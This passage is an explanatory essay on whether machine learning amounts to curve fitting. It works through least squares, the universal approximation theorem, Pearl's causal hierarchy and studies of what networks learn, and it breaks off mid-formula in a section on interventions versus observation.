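# Is machine learning merely curve fitting? Statistical fitting and experimental science

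## What does it mean to say that machine learning is curve fitting?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies programs which improve at a task by adjusting to data, whereas older programs followed rules that a programmer had written. Its dominant form, deep learning, uses neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. Programs that recognise faces, translate text and hold conversations use deep learning. Curve fitting is a much older practice in which a scientist plots some measurements, picks a type of curve, and finds the curve of that type that passes closest to the points.

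In 2018 the computer scientist Judea Pearl said that the achievements of deep learning amount to curve fitting. Critics of the field use the phrase to belittle it, but some practitioners use it as a plain description. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025), a physics text, uses the heading "Deep Learning is non-linear curve fitting" without presenting it as a criticism. Whether the description is right is therefore a separate question from whether it is a criticism. Pearl was contrasting curve fitting with experimental science, in which people change something on purpose to find out what it affects. A very small example of curve fitting will help show how far that contrast holds.

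### Three points and two curves

Suppose someone has three measurements. When x was 1, y was 2; when x was 2, y was 3; when x was 3, y was 5. What will y be when x is 4?

The simplest approach is to try a straight line, y = a + bx. The numbers a and b are the line's parameters, and curve fitting means choosing the parameters of a function so that its outputs match the given data as closely as possible. The usual measure of mismatch is the sum of the squared errors:

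L = (a + b − 2)² + (a + 2b − 3)² + (a + 3b − 5)²

L is smallest when a = 1/3 and b = 1.5, where it equals 1/6. This least-squares line misses each point slightly and predicts 6.33 at x = 4.

A parabola has three parameters, and y = 0.5x² − 0.5x + 2 goes through all three points exactly and predicts 8 at x = 4. Its squared error is zero, so it beats the line on the measure used to choose the line. That is a weak reason to believe it, because any three points with different x values, even pure noise, lie exactly on some parabola (or on a straight line, its limiting case). Infinitely many other curves also fit perfectly. Adding a multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) to the parabola leaves it unchanged at all three points, and the right multiple can make the prediction at x = 4 any number. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, recalls a quip attributed to the mathematician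 John von Neumann that four parameters were enough to fit an elephant and a fifth would make the trunk wiggle.

We can't tell from the three points alone which curve to trust, but knowing where they came from might help. If the numbers 2, 3, 5 are the first three primes, the next is 7 and both curves are wrong. If they come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, the next is 8. The parabola is then right at x = 4 but wrong at x = 5, where it gives 12 instead of 13. If they are readings from an instrument that is accurate only to half a unit, the line's small misses are about what we would expect, and there is little reason to use a more complicated curve. Statisticians use the term "hypothesis space" for the set of functions or explanations from which a learner chooses. Here somebody chose straight lines or parabolas as that set before the fitting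 began.

### The same procedure with more parameters

For a straight line, algebra gives the best parameters directly. For a neural network there is generally no such formula, so engineers use a method called gradient descent, which also works on the line. Suppose it starts with a = 0 and b = 0, where L is 38. The slopes, which measure how steeply L changes as each parameter rises, are −20 for a and −46 for b, so raising either one reduces the error. Gradient descent moves each parameter against its slope by a hundredth of the slope's size, to a = 0.2 and b = 0.46, and L drops to about 17. After about a thousand repetitions, a and b are very near 1/3 and 1.5.

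A neural network replaces a + bx with a more elaborate function. Each of its layers multiplies its inputs by some numbers, adds others, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function, often one that turns negative values into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Those numbers are the parameters, and there may be billions of them. Engineers call the measure of mismatch the loss, and they lower it by gradient descent, just as with the line. Rothschild (2026) points out in *The New Associationism* that linear regression and many other techniques also minimise a loss over training data. Deep learning differs from them in the class of functions it searches.

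To illustrate the result, Freeborn trained a small network, with two inner layers of 24 units each, on 262,144 points sampled from a smooth landscape with a peak and a crater. The network learned a surface made of flat patches joined at their edges, a bit like a cut gemstone. Every network of this type computes a function of this kind, in many more dimensions, and Freeborn concludes that "taken literally, neural networks really are sophisticated curve fitters".

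The "points" can be almost anything. For a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the input is a passage of text with a word missing and the correct output is the missing word. For an image generator, engineers add random noise to a picture and train the network to predict the noise. Chess is harder because the only signal is a win or a loss after many moves. One solution is to train the network to predict how promising a position is, using its own estimates from later in the game as the targets. Rothschild thinks popular accounts give too much credit to faster hardware and too little to the work of recasting problems so that there is a usable error to reduce.

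Engineers build networks to handle examples whose answers are not already known. They therefore set some of the data aside, fit the network to the rest, and measure its error on the part they held back. A fitted function's generalisation is how well it does on cases it was not fitted to. If we hold back the last of the three points and fit a line to the other two, we get y = x + 1, which predicts 4 for the last point, where the true value is 5.

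A good score on held-out data is a guide to future performance only if the future cases come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of cases, produced in the same way. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this as the typical assumption of classical learning theory. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) note that when the assumption holds, some learning algorithms provably approach the lowest achievable error as the data grow, so it is not very surprising that machines match people at such tasks. When it doesn't hold, that guarantee no longer applies, and a vision system, for example, may fail to recognise a familiar object in an unusual setting. Schölkopf and colleagues give the medical example of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease, whose accuracy suffered from socio-economic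 factors in clinics in Thailand.

Acting on a prediction can also break the assumption. Schölkopf and colleagues mention that the number of storks in Europe is a reasonable predictor of the human birth rate, but bringing in more storks would not produce more babies. Counts of storks and births are observational data, which are records of what happened when nobody set the variables on purpose. Bringing in storks would be an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside and overriding whatever would otherwise have determined it. The correlation may well be due to a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together even if neither affects the other. The amount of open countryside is a plausible candidate.

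### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

People who expect a great deal from fitting sometimes appeal to a mathematical result from 1989, the universal approximation theorem. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved one version. Take any continuous function f of several variables, each running from 0 to 1, and any tolerance ε above zero, however small. Then there is a sum of the form

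G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + θ₁) + … + αₙσ(wₙ·x + θₙ)

that stays within ε of f at every point of the region. Here σ is a fixed continuous function that goes from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right, and the sum is a neural network with a single inner layer of n units. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, reached a similar result independently.

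The theorem guarantees that some network comes close to any continuous function on a bounded region, but Cybenko put no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights, and Hornik and colleagues wrote that their results leave open how many units a given accuracy needs. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the right parameters. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that a superb set of parameters may exist and gradient descent may never reach it. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) treats three questions as separate branches of theory: which functions a network can represent (the subject of this theorem), whether training reaches a useful one, and whether the result works beyond the training sample.

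The words "on a bounded region" also matter, because two functions that are nearly indistinguishable inside a region can differ greatly outside it. Between x = 1 and x = 3, the line and the parabola from the earlier example never differ by more than a third of a unit, but at x = 10 they differ by almost 32.

Both sides of the argument about AI have drawn conclusions that the theorem doesn't support. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) disputes the argument that a big enough network can produce intelligent behaviour because such behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs. The paper replies, rightly it seems, that the theorem shows the capacity to represent functions isn't the bottleneck, but leaves open whether a network can learn the function in question. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the theorem, that a network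 "knows nothing outside the support of the data", which doesn't follow either. The lack of a guarantee of success outside the region doesn't guarantee failure there. Whether a particular network copes with unfamiliar cases is a question for experiment. The theorem doesn't even separate neural networks from old-fashioned curve fitting, since polynomials have the same property, and Cybenko presents the result as a generalisation of approximation by Fourier series, which are sums of sine and cosine waves.

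### What Darwiche and Pearl meant

A year before Pearl, his UCLA colleague Darwiche (2017) had put the point this way in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, which distinguishes two ways of building AI. In the "model-based" approach, a programmer represents knowledge about, say, dogs and hats, and the program reasons with it to work out what is in a photograph. In the "function-based" approach, the programmer treats the task as "function-fitting", with pixels as input and labels as output. Darwiche thought the success of the second approach was remarkable, but that it showed more about the tasks than about the networks, because some abilities that people associate with thinking turned out to be simple enough to capture by fitting. He mentioned the term "curve-fitting" in a footnote, with the reservation that it underplays how rich the structure of these functions is.

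Darwiche illustrates what fitting leaves out with a device in which someone blows air into a balloon and the balloon raises a lever. By recording the amount of air and the height of the lever, one can fit a function that predicts the height very well. But unlike a model of the mechanism, the function does not represent what happens if someone pinches the balloon.

Pearl made the famous remark in the spring of 2018, around the publication of a popular book on cause and effect, and expanded on it in an interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*. He had won the Turing Award largely for methods that let machines reason with probabilities, such as inferring malaria from a fever and a recent trip to Africa. He complained that the field had not moved beyond this kind of reasoning. Deep learning found associations in data, and however skilfully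 it was done, this was "still a curve-fitting exercise, albeit complex and nontrivial". He was still very impressed, because nobody had expected "that so many problems could be solved by pure curve fitting". As the next step, he proposed a robot scientist that could "plan an experiment and find new answers to pending scientific questions". He expected people to program models of reality into machines first, perhaps within ten years, and machines later to propose such models themselves and check them against evidence.

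People who quote the remark as a sneer tend to leave out that part and the argument behind the remark, which Pearl had set out that January in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. The paper considers the obvious objection that the comparison is unfair, because curve fitters maximise fit whereas deep learning tries to avoid fitting too closely. Pearl answers that the choice of objective makes no difference. A system that optimises any property of the observed data, "while making no reference to the world outside the data", stays on the lowest rung of what he calls the ladder of causation, a ranking of questions by the kind of knowledge they require. His example is a shop that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price. The shop can't learn this from old sales records, because customers may react differently to the new price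 than they did when prices rose for other reasons. Held-out test data wouldn't help, since they come from the same records.

Three years later, in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, Pearl (2021) recast the contrast as one between "data fitting" and "data interpreting". He describes data fitters as believing that the secret of rational decisions lies in the data, while data interpreters use data to help them understand the process that generated it. The person who recognises 2, 3, 5 as primes is interpreting. Pearl called for combining the two approaches. He also argued that choosing which experiment to run takes some theory of what outcome to expect from each.

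### Four claims that "merely" runs together

On the first page of the January 2018 paper, Pearl makes four claims about learning machines. They improve by optimising parameters. The information that drives them is almost entirely statistical. Most of them contain no representation from which one could derive answers to "what if?" questions. None then in operation could answer such a question about an intervention it had not met before, such as a ban on cigarettes. These claims concern, in order, how engineers train a system, what data they use, what the system has learned, and what it can do once deployed. "Merely curve fitting" can mean any of the four, and one can be true of a system when another is false.

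The claim about the training procedure is roughly true, both of the systems of 2018 and of the newer ones Rothschild discusses. These include systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a reward, and is adjusted to earn more. The complaint dates back at least to 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, whom Rothschild quotes, contrasted learning by "adjusting parameters" with learning by "framing hypotheses and evaluating them against evidence".

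The meaning of a fitted slope depends on how the data were collected. Let x be the amount of fertiliser on a field and y the size of the crop, and suppose there are a few hundred fields instead of three points. If farmers chose how much fertiliser to use, a slope of 1.5 may only mean that richer farmers buy more fertiliser and also own better soil. If an experimenter assigned the amounts at random, the same slope estimates the effect of an extra unit of fertiliser on the crop. The loss and the arithmetic are identical in both cases. Pearl accepts this, and lists randomised trials among the ways to estimate the effect of an intervention. So the limit he describes comes from the data and the assumptions one brings to them, not from minimising a loss.

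The claim about data is roughly accurate for a network trained on labelled photographs. It is less accurate for a program that learns a game by playing it, because the program's own moves produce the positions it learns from. Text is harder to judge because people write down the results of their experiments. Pearl revised his view on this in 2023.

The claim about what a system has learned is harder to judge from the outside. Darwiche's function from air to lever height need not contain anything that corresponds to a balloon, but it could. A function that computes the balloon's size as an intermediate step might give the same answers on every recorded case as one that doesn't, and the loss would be the same. Someone at a workshop raised a version of this objection, telling Darwiche that deep learning learns representations and not just functions. He replied that choosing a network's architecture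 is "function engineering", a way of narrowing the class of available functions. That seems a fair account of what the engineers do, but it doesn't explain what the network then learns through gradient descent. To find that out, one has to look inside the network or test it under changed conditions.

Rothschild distinguishes the slow adjustment of parameters during training from the fast processing a deployed system does afterwards, and argues that this processing can resemble reasoning much more than it resembles training. A system may also have parts that nobody fitted. Darwiche made this point about AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go, which combined neural networks with decades-old search techniques. Whether a given system can plan an experiment is a question about performance, so it should be tested by giving the system one to plan.

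People often establish the claim about procedure, which is easy, and then assume the claim about performance without arguing for it. The opposite mistake is about as common. People see a system do something impressive and conclude that it can't have come from curve fitting.

### "Science fits curves too"

People often reply to Pearl that scientists fit curves too, which is true. Darwiche himself compares function-fitting to what students do in a physics or chemistry laboratory. Astronomy provides a grander example. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler found that an ellipse with the Sun at one focus matched them. If Kepler's work counts as curve fitting, it is odd to describe curve fitting with the word "merely".

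The retort answers the sneer well, but it answers the argument less well because it leaves out everything that happened before the fitting. Suppose a student plots the pressure of a gas against its volume. The student chose to vary the volume, set each value, kept the temperature steady and read the gauge, so every point on the graph is the result of an intervention. The student, or the teacher, also knew what sort of curve to try. Finding the parameters was probably the quickest step. Kepler could not move the planets, but he did have to arrive at the ellipse. According to Freeborn, Brahe could predict positions by interpolating between observations, whereas Kepler could derive them from a model.

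So fitting is one part of science, along with choosing what to vary, varying it, and proposing possible explanations. The retort does not explain how a machine would do these other parts. A defender of machine learning can reply that a network might learn them by fitting too, given enough records of people doing them. That may be so, but it depends on what such networks turn out to be able to do, and Kepler's fitting of an ellipse is no evidence either way.

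## What does a neural network learn when it is fitted?

Darwiche's function from air to lever height may or may not contain anything like a balloon. People who say that deep learning is merely curve fitting usually assume that trained networks contain nothing of the kind. Some think of a trained network as a lookup table that stores the training examples with their answers. Others think it also fills in the gaps between those examples. Researchers have tested both ideas, and a famous early experiment seemed to support the first.

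### Networks can memorise noise

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained ordinary image networks on randomly labelled pictures. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. One frog might be labelled a ship and the next a truck, so a network could fit the labels only by memorising them. A network with about 1.6 million parameters memorised them all. It classified 9.78% of new pictures correctly, about what guessing would give with ten classes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of roughly a million random labels.

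This shows that neural networks can memorise, but it doesn't prove that they do nothing else, as people sometimes claim. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same network with the same settings on the true labels, it again fitted every training picture, but it also got about 86% of new pictures right. A lookup table has no entry for a new picture, so the network must have learned something else from the true labels. We can't work out what it learned from the quality of the fit, because the fit was perfect both times. A simpler network, without a built-in way to detect the same pattern in different parts of a picture, also fitted all the true labels but got only 52% of new pictures right.

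A neural network can memorise and learn at the same time. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks memorised the wrong labels and still learned from the right ones, though they did steadily worse on new pictures as the share of random labels rose. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that even networks fitted to purely random labels learn properties of the images, which can help when they are later trained on a real task.

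All this was hard to explain with the standard theory of generalisation. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, that theory applies to hypothesis spaces that are not too flexible. With enough data, it is likely that all the functions in such a space have about the same error on new examples as on the training examples. The set of straight lines easily meets this condition, but the set of functions that a large network can compute is too flexible for any realistic amount of data, because it includes a function for every possible labelling of the training examples.

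As a model gains parameters, its error on new cases often falls, rises, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described this pattern in 2019 and named it double descent. Textbooks used to teach only the first fall and the rise, which they explained as the model starting to fit noise. The error peaks roughly where the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly. At that point typically only one function fits, just as only one parabola passes through three points, and it has to bend as far as necessary to fit the noise. Beyond the peak, many functions fit the data perfectly, and the training method determines which one the model learns.

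For example, if we fit the line y = a + bx to a single data point, y = 2 at x = 1, every line with a + b = 2 fits perfectly. Gradient descent starting from a = 0 and b = 0 raises both parameters equally, because the error is equally sensitive to each, and stops at a = 1 and b = 1. Of all the perfect fits, this one has the smallest sum of squared parameters. Zhang and colleagues point out that gradient descent similarly tends to find small parameters in linear models generally, but they add that this doesn't explain why some network designs generalise better than others.

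Many researchers have concluded that training favours simple functions and that simple functions generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern small hypothesis spaces, whereas this newer explanation concerns individual functions with small parameters or short descriptions. No theorem connects that kind of simplicity to generalisation. Favouring such functions helps only if the world happens to suit them, and calling them "simple" makes this assumption easy to miss. The objection seems fair, and it leaves no general proof of what fitting will find, so one has to look at particular networks.

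### What counts as filling in the gaps?

Sterkenburg and colleagues use "interpolation" to mean a perfect fit to the training data. In the older sense, interpolation means estimating a value between known points, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond them. If the known points are at x = 1, 2 and 3, estimating the value at 2.5 is interpolation and estimating it at 10 is extrapolation. With several inputs, the usual definition relies on the convex hull, which for two inputs is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. A prediction is interpolation if the new case falls inside the hull and extrapolation if it falls outside.

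Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that by this definition neural networks hardly ever interpolate. In a simplified case, each example consists of d numbers drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A new example then lies about √d from the centre. The distances that N training examples extend in the direction of the new one follow the same bell curve, and the largest is around √(2 ln N). The hull can't extend further in that direction than its most extreme point, so the new example lies outside the hull whenever d is much larger than 2 ln N.

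A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and there are 50,000 training pictures. If those numbers were independent draws from a bell curve, a new example would be about 55 units from the centre, while the hull would extend less than 5 units in that direction. Even with only 100 numbers per example, the hull would need more than 10²¹ training examples to reach a new one. Real pixels are not independent, but Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun found that test pictures from standard collections also fell outside the hull.

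That refutes the claim that networks succeed because they interpolate, if interpolation is defined by convex hulls, but it doesn't show that they can handle unfamiliar cases. A new photograph of a cat lies outside the hull of a million others because its pixels differ in thousands of slight ways, though nobody would call it unusual. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun conclude that this definition of interpolation is a poor indicator of generalisation. It seems more useful to ask whether a network follows the rule that produced its data, since a rule can still work beyond the range of those data. Researchers have been able to determine this for a few small networks.

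### Addition on a clock face

Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network most language models use, to add modulo a larger number. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The researchers then examined the inner workings of the trained networks to find out how the networks did the addition.

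The networks had learned to turn numbers into angles. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps. Call the modulus p, pick a whole number k, and let ω = 2πk/p. The network first represents a by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and does the same for b. It then combines them with an identity familiar from school trigonometry, and a matching one for the sine:

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

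Finally, it gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b)) cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b)) sin(ωc)

The right answer scores 1, the highest possible value. On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so nine becomes 270 degrees and five becomes 150. They add up to 420, which is 60 after a full turn, and 60 degrees is two o'clock. The answer 2 therefore scores 1, but the answer 3 scores almost as high, at 0.87. Adding the scores from several values of k widens the gap. With k = 5, the answer 2 still scores 1 but the answer 3 scores −0.87, so the totals over both values of k are 2 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one.

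In "grokking", a network fits its training examples early but does well on held-out ones only much later. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks first memorised the training pairs, much like a lookup table. The trigonometric mechanism then grew gradually, and in a last phase training removed the memorised part.

The training also penalised large parameters, through a term that engineers add to the measure of mismatch. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* proposes that this penalty leads gradient descent to replace a table that already fits, because the general method can give equally confident answers with smaller parameters. On this account, a change that people might otherwise credit to insight is partly due to the penalty.

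Networks can solve the same task in somewhat different ways. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two algorithms found in networks trained on modular addition, the "Clock" method above and a less familiar one called "Pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the variants share one more abstract algorithm. Modular addition is an easy case for learning a rule because there are finitely many numbers and they appear in training, so only the pairs are new at test time.

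### A board inside a move predictor

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and they turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer that learned to continue lists of Othello moves with legal moves. The lists named the squares where players had put discs, and the network never saw a board or the rules. It might have learned patterns in the lists, such as which squares tend to follow which, or it might have kept track of the colour of the disc on each occupied square.

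To find out, the researchers trained probes, which are small separate classifiers, to tell from the network's internal activity whether a given square was black, white or empty. Probes that were small neural networks did this very accurately, but linear probes, which only take weighted sums, did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that this was because the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and colour only indirectly. This suits the task of naming legal moves, since the rules are the same for both sides. Linear probes also worked well when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty".

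A successful probe is only moderate evidence that a network represents a property, because the probe may have learned to compute the property itself. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describe a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They warn that probes and related tools can likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random parameters.

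The Othello researchers also ran a stronger test, in which they edited the board inside the network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains the simpler version, which takes the internal activity that represents an empty square and pushes it in the direction that stands for "mine". The network then predicts moves that would be legal on the altered board. This edit is an intervention in the sense of the previous section, but on the network instead of the game. It shows that the encoded board helps to produce the predictions and is not merely correlated with them. It is hard to see how an accident would produce the particular moves that the edited board allows, although Méloux and colleagues report that even causal methods can mislead. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the investigation with seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2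 and Mistral, and reports more direct evidence that they learn the board.

Researchers call this a world model, meaning an internal representation of how an environment works that a system uses to predict it. They still dispute how complete the Othello world model is. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took networks that already predicted Othello moves and trained them a little further to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructions often contained mistakes, but even a wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. The networks seemed to have recovered enough of the position to predict moves. Training on moves still helped with the task of telling which colour had more discs, where a transformer trained first on moves reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

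### Orbits without gravity

The main experiment by Vafa and colleagues bears most directly on whether fitting can yield a scientific law. They simulated solar systems with up to ten planets and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million such sequences to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planet stayed put.

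Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and the sun as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had been using something like this law to predict positions, it ought to have learned quickly to output the force. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on the orbits of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the force poorly at the other points. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions, a method called symbolic regression. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

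If a planet is too light to move its sun noticeably, its path doesn't depend on its mass, so the path can't reveal the mass that the formula needs. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the training data, which left only the distance to account for. They also ran a control in which a very simple method, averaging the two most similar stored cases, received the true masses, positions and velocities. The symbolic regression then found Newton's law in all five samples. The control is close to a lookup table, and it succeeded because it had the right variables. The transformer, though far more complex, apparently hadn't organised what it knew around those variables.

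Two further checks gave similar results. A network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other, led to another wrong formula. Three language models from mid-2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also mostly did badly when given 450 positions and the force at ten of them. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, and models have improved greatly since, so this last result is weak evidence about current systems.

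Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network's design was at fault. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had recovered only a rough map of space, and a network without accurate distances is unlikely to learn an inverse-square law. They switched to ordinary continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions in training to stop small errors from building up. They also used a simpler task, with one planet at a time and a sun of fixed mass.

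The network then learned ellipses. With 100 past positions as input, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 means a perfect match) and the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues gave the network only the last two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the dimensions of the orbit less well (about 0.9).

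This is good evidence that an ordinary transformer can represent forces, but weaker evidence that it will find them unaided. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that in Newton's mechanics the last two determine the next. They also relied on probes, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tested whether the network could apply what it had learned to a new task. The network that fitted ellipses predicted orbits better than the one that computed forces, because a long stretch of curve is less sensitive to noise. Fitting selects whatever lowers the error, which here was Kepler's description rather than the law Newton later used to explain it.

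### When the easiest pattern is the wrong one

A network can also lower its error by using a regularity that comes from how people collected the data rather than from the thing being studied, which researchers call shortcut learning. John Zech and colleagues found a clear case in 2018 when they trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several American hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from one of these, Mount Sinai in New York, showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Networks could identify almost without error which of the two an X-ray came from, partly from details such as the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image.

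A network trained on both collections could therefore do quite well by recognising the hospital while largely ignoring the lungs. Held-out X-rays from the same two places wouldn't reveal this, because the hospital predicts the diagnosis in them too. The network did markedly worse on X-rays from a third hospital system. Nothing had gone wrong with the fitting, because the hospital did predict the diagnosis in the training data.

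### How much of a network can anyone explain?

Zech and colleagues could discover the shortcut because they had a third hospital to test on and some idea of what to look for. Likewise, the researchers who studied the Othello and orbit networks already knew the rules of the game or the law of gravity and searched for them. Explaining a network completely, without such hints, is far harder. Hilton's *AlgZoo* (2026) presents some tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has studied. The largest that its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, from a family whose task is to find the second-largest number in a list, but did not succeed.

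The companies that build large models have accordingly set more modest goals. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the inner workings of its models fully. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that complete accounts have proven difficult and that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had explained a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata is more hopeful, and in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. That would help greatly if true, but researchers would still have to work out what procedure the neurons carry out together.

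So far, the most convincing examples of learned structure come from small networks whose training task could hardly be done well without it. A network needs some method of addition to add pairs it hasn't seen, and it must represent most of the board to name legal moves. But it can predict orbits very accurately without any notion of force. None of these studies shows a network that was trained only to predict, arrived at a general law without being steered towards it, and then used that law to answer a new kind of question. The studies don't rule this out, and their findings from small networks may not hold for the largest language models, whose training text includes Newton's law.

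## Why can observation alone not tell us what an intervention would do?

Pearl's argument applies however much a network extracts from its data. Even recovering every probability in the data exactly would not be enough to determine what an intervention would do, because the same probabilities can fit several accounts of the world that predict different effects. The argument is mathematical, and it can be followed using only two yes-or-no variables.

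### The ladder of causation

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, the rungs of his ladder, and gives each its own notation. The lowest rung is association, or seeing. Its notation is P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where x holds. For example, a shop can use its receipts to work out the probability that a customer who buys toothpaste also buys floss.

The middle level is intervention, or doing. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y if someone sets X to x from outside. This can be very different from P(y | x), as with the storks and the birth rate.

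The top level of Pearl's hierarchy is counterfactuals, or imagining. P(yₓ | x′, y′) is the probability that y would have happened if X had been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. Someone who took an aspirin and got better asks a counterfactual question when they wonder whether the headache would have gone away anyway. According to Pearl, anyone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations, but the reverse does not hold.

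Even a perfect experiment leaves some counterfactual questions open. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical trial in which half of the treated patients survive, and so do half of the untreated patients. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save the half who would otherwise die and kill the half who would otherwise live. If a treated patient dies, that patient would have died anyway in the first case but would have survived without treatment in the second. The trial can't show which case is true, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

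The charge of curve fitting mostly concerns the lower step, from seeing to doing.

### Three stories behind the same numbers

Suppose a clinic has records of 100 patients. Of the 50 who took a pill, 40 recovered, and of the 50 who didn't, 10 recovered. Let X = 1 mean that a patient took the pill and Y = 1 that the patient recovered. Then P(X=1) = 0.5, P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2. To set chance aside, imagine the same proportions in millions of patients. At least three mechanisms would produce these probabilities.

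One possibility is that the pill works, and that half of the patients happen to take it, which raises their chance of recovery from 20% to 80%.

Recovery may lead people to take the pill. Half of the patients recover on their own, and people who feel well are more likely to visit the counter where the clinic hands out the pill. Eighty percent of those who have recovered pick it up, compared with 20% of the rest.

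Or something that nobody recorded may affect both whether patients take the pill and whether they recover. For example, half of the patients, at random, might have a mild form of the disease and the other half a severe form. All of the mild patients take the pill, and none of the severe ones do. 80% of the mild patients and 20% of the severe ones recover, and these rates would be the same whether or not they took the pill.

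Suppose the clinic makes everyone take the pill, written do(X=1). If the pill works, 80% recover. If recovery comes first, the pill doesn't affect it, and 50% recover as before. If severity affects both pill-taking and recovery, 80% of the mild half and 20% of the severe half recover, for an overall rate of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, or 50%.

| What produces the data | P(Y=1 given X=1) | P(Y=1 given do(X=1)) | P(Y=1 given do(X=0)) |
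|---|---|---|---|
| The pill works | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Recovery leads to the pill | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hidden severity affects both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the clinic also recorded dates, and patients took the pill before they recovered, that would rule out the explanation in which recovery comes first, but not the one involving hidden severity.

The example also explains why Pearl says the choice of training objective makes no difference. A loss is an average over the data, and with unlimited data it becomes

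L(θ) = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(θ; x, y)

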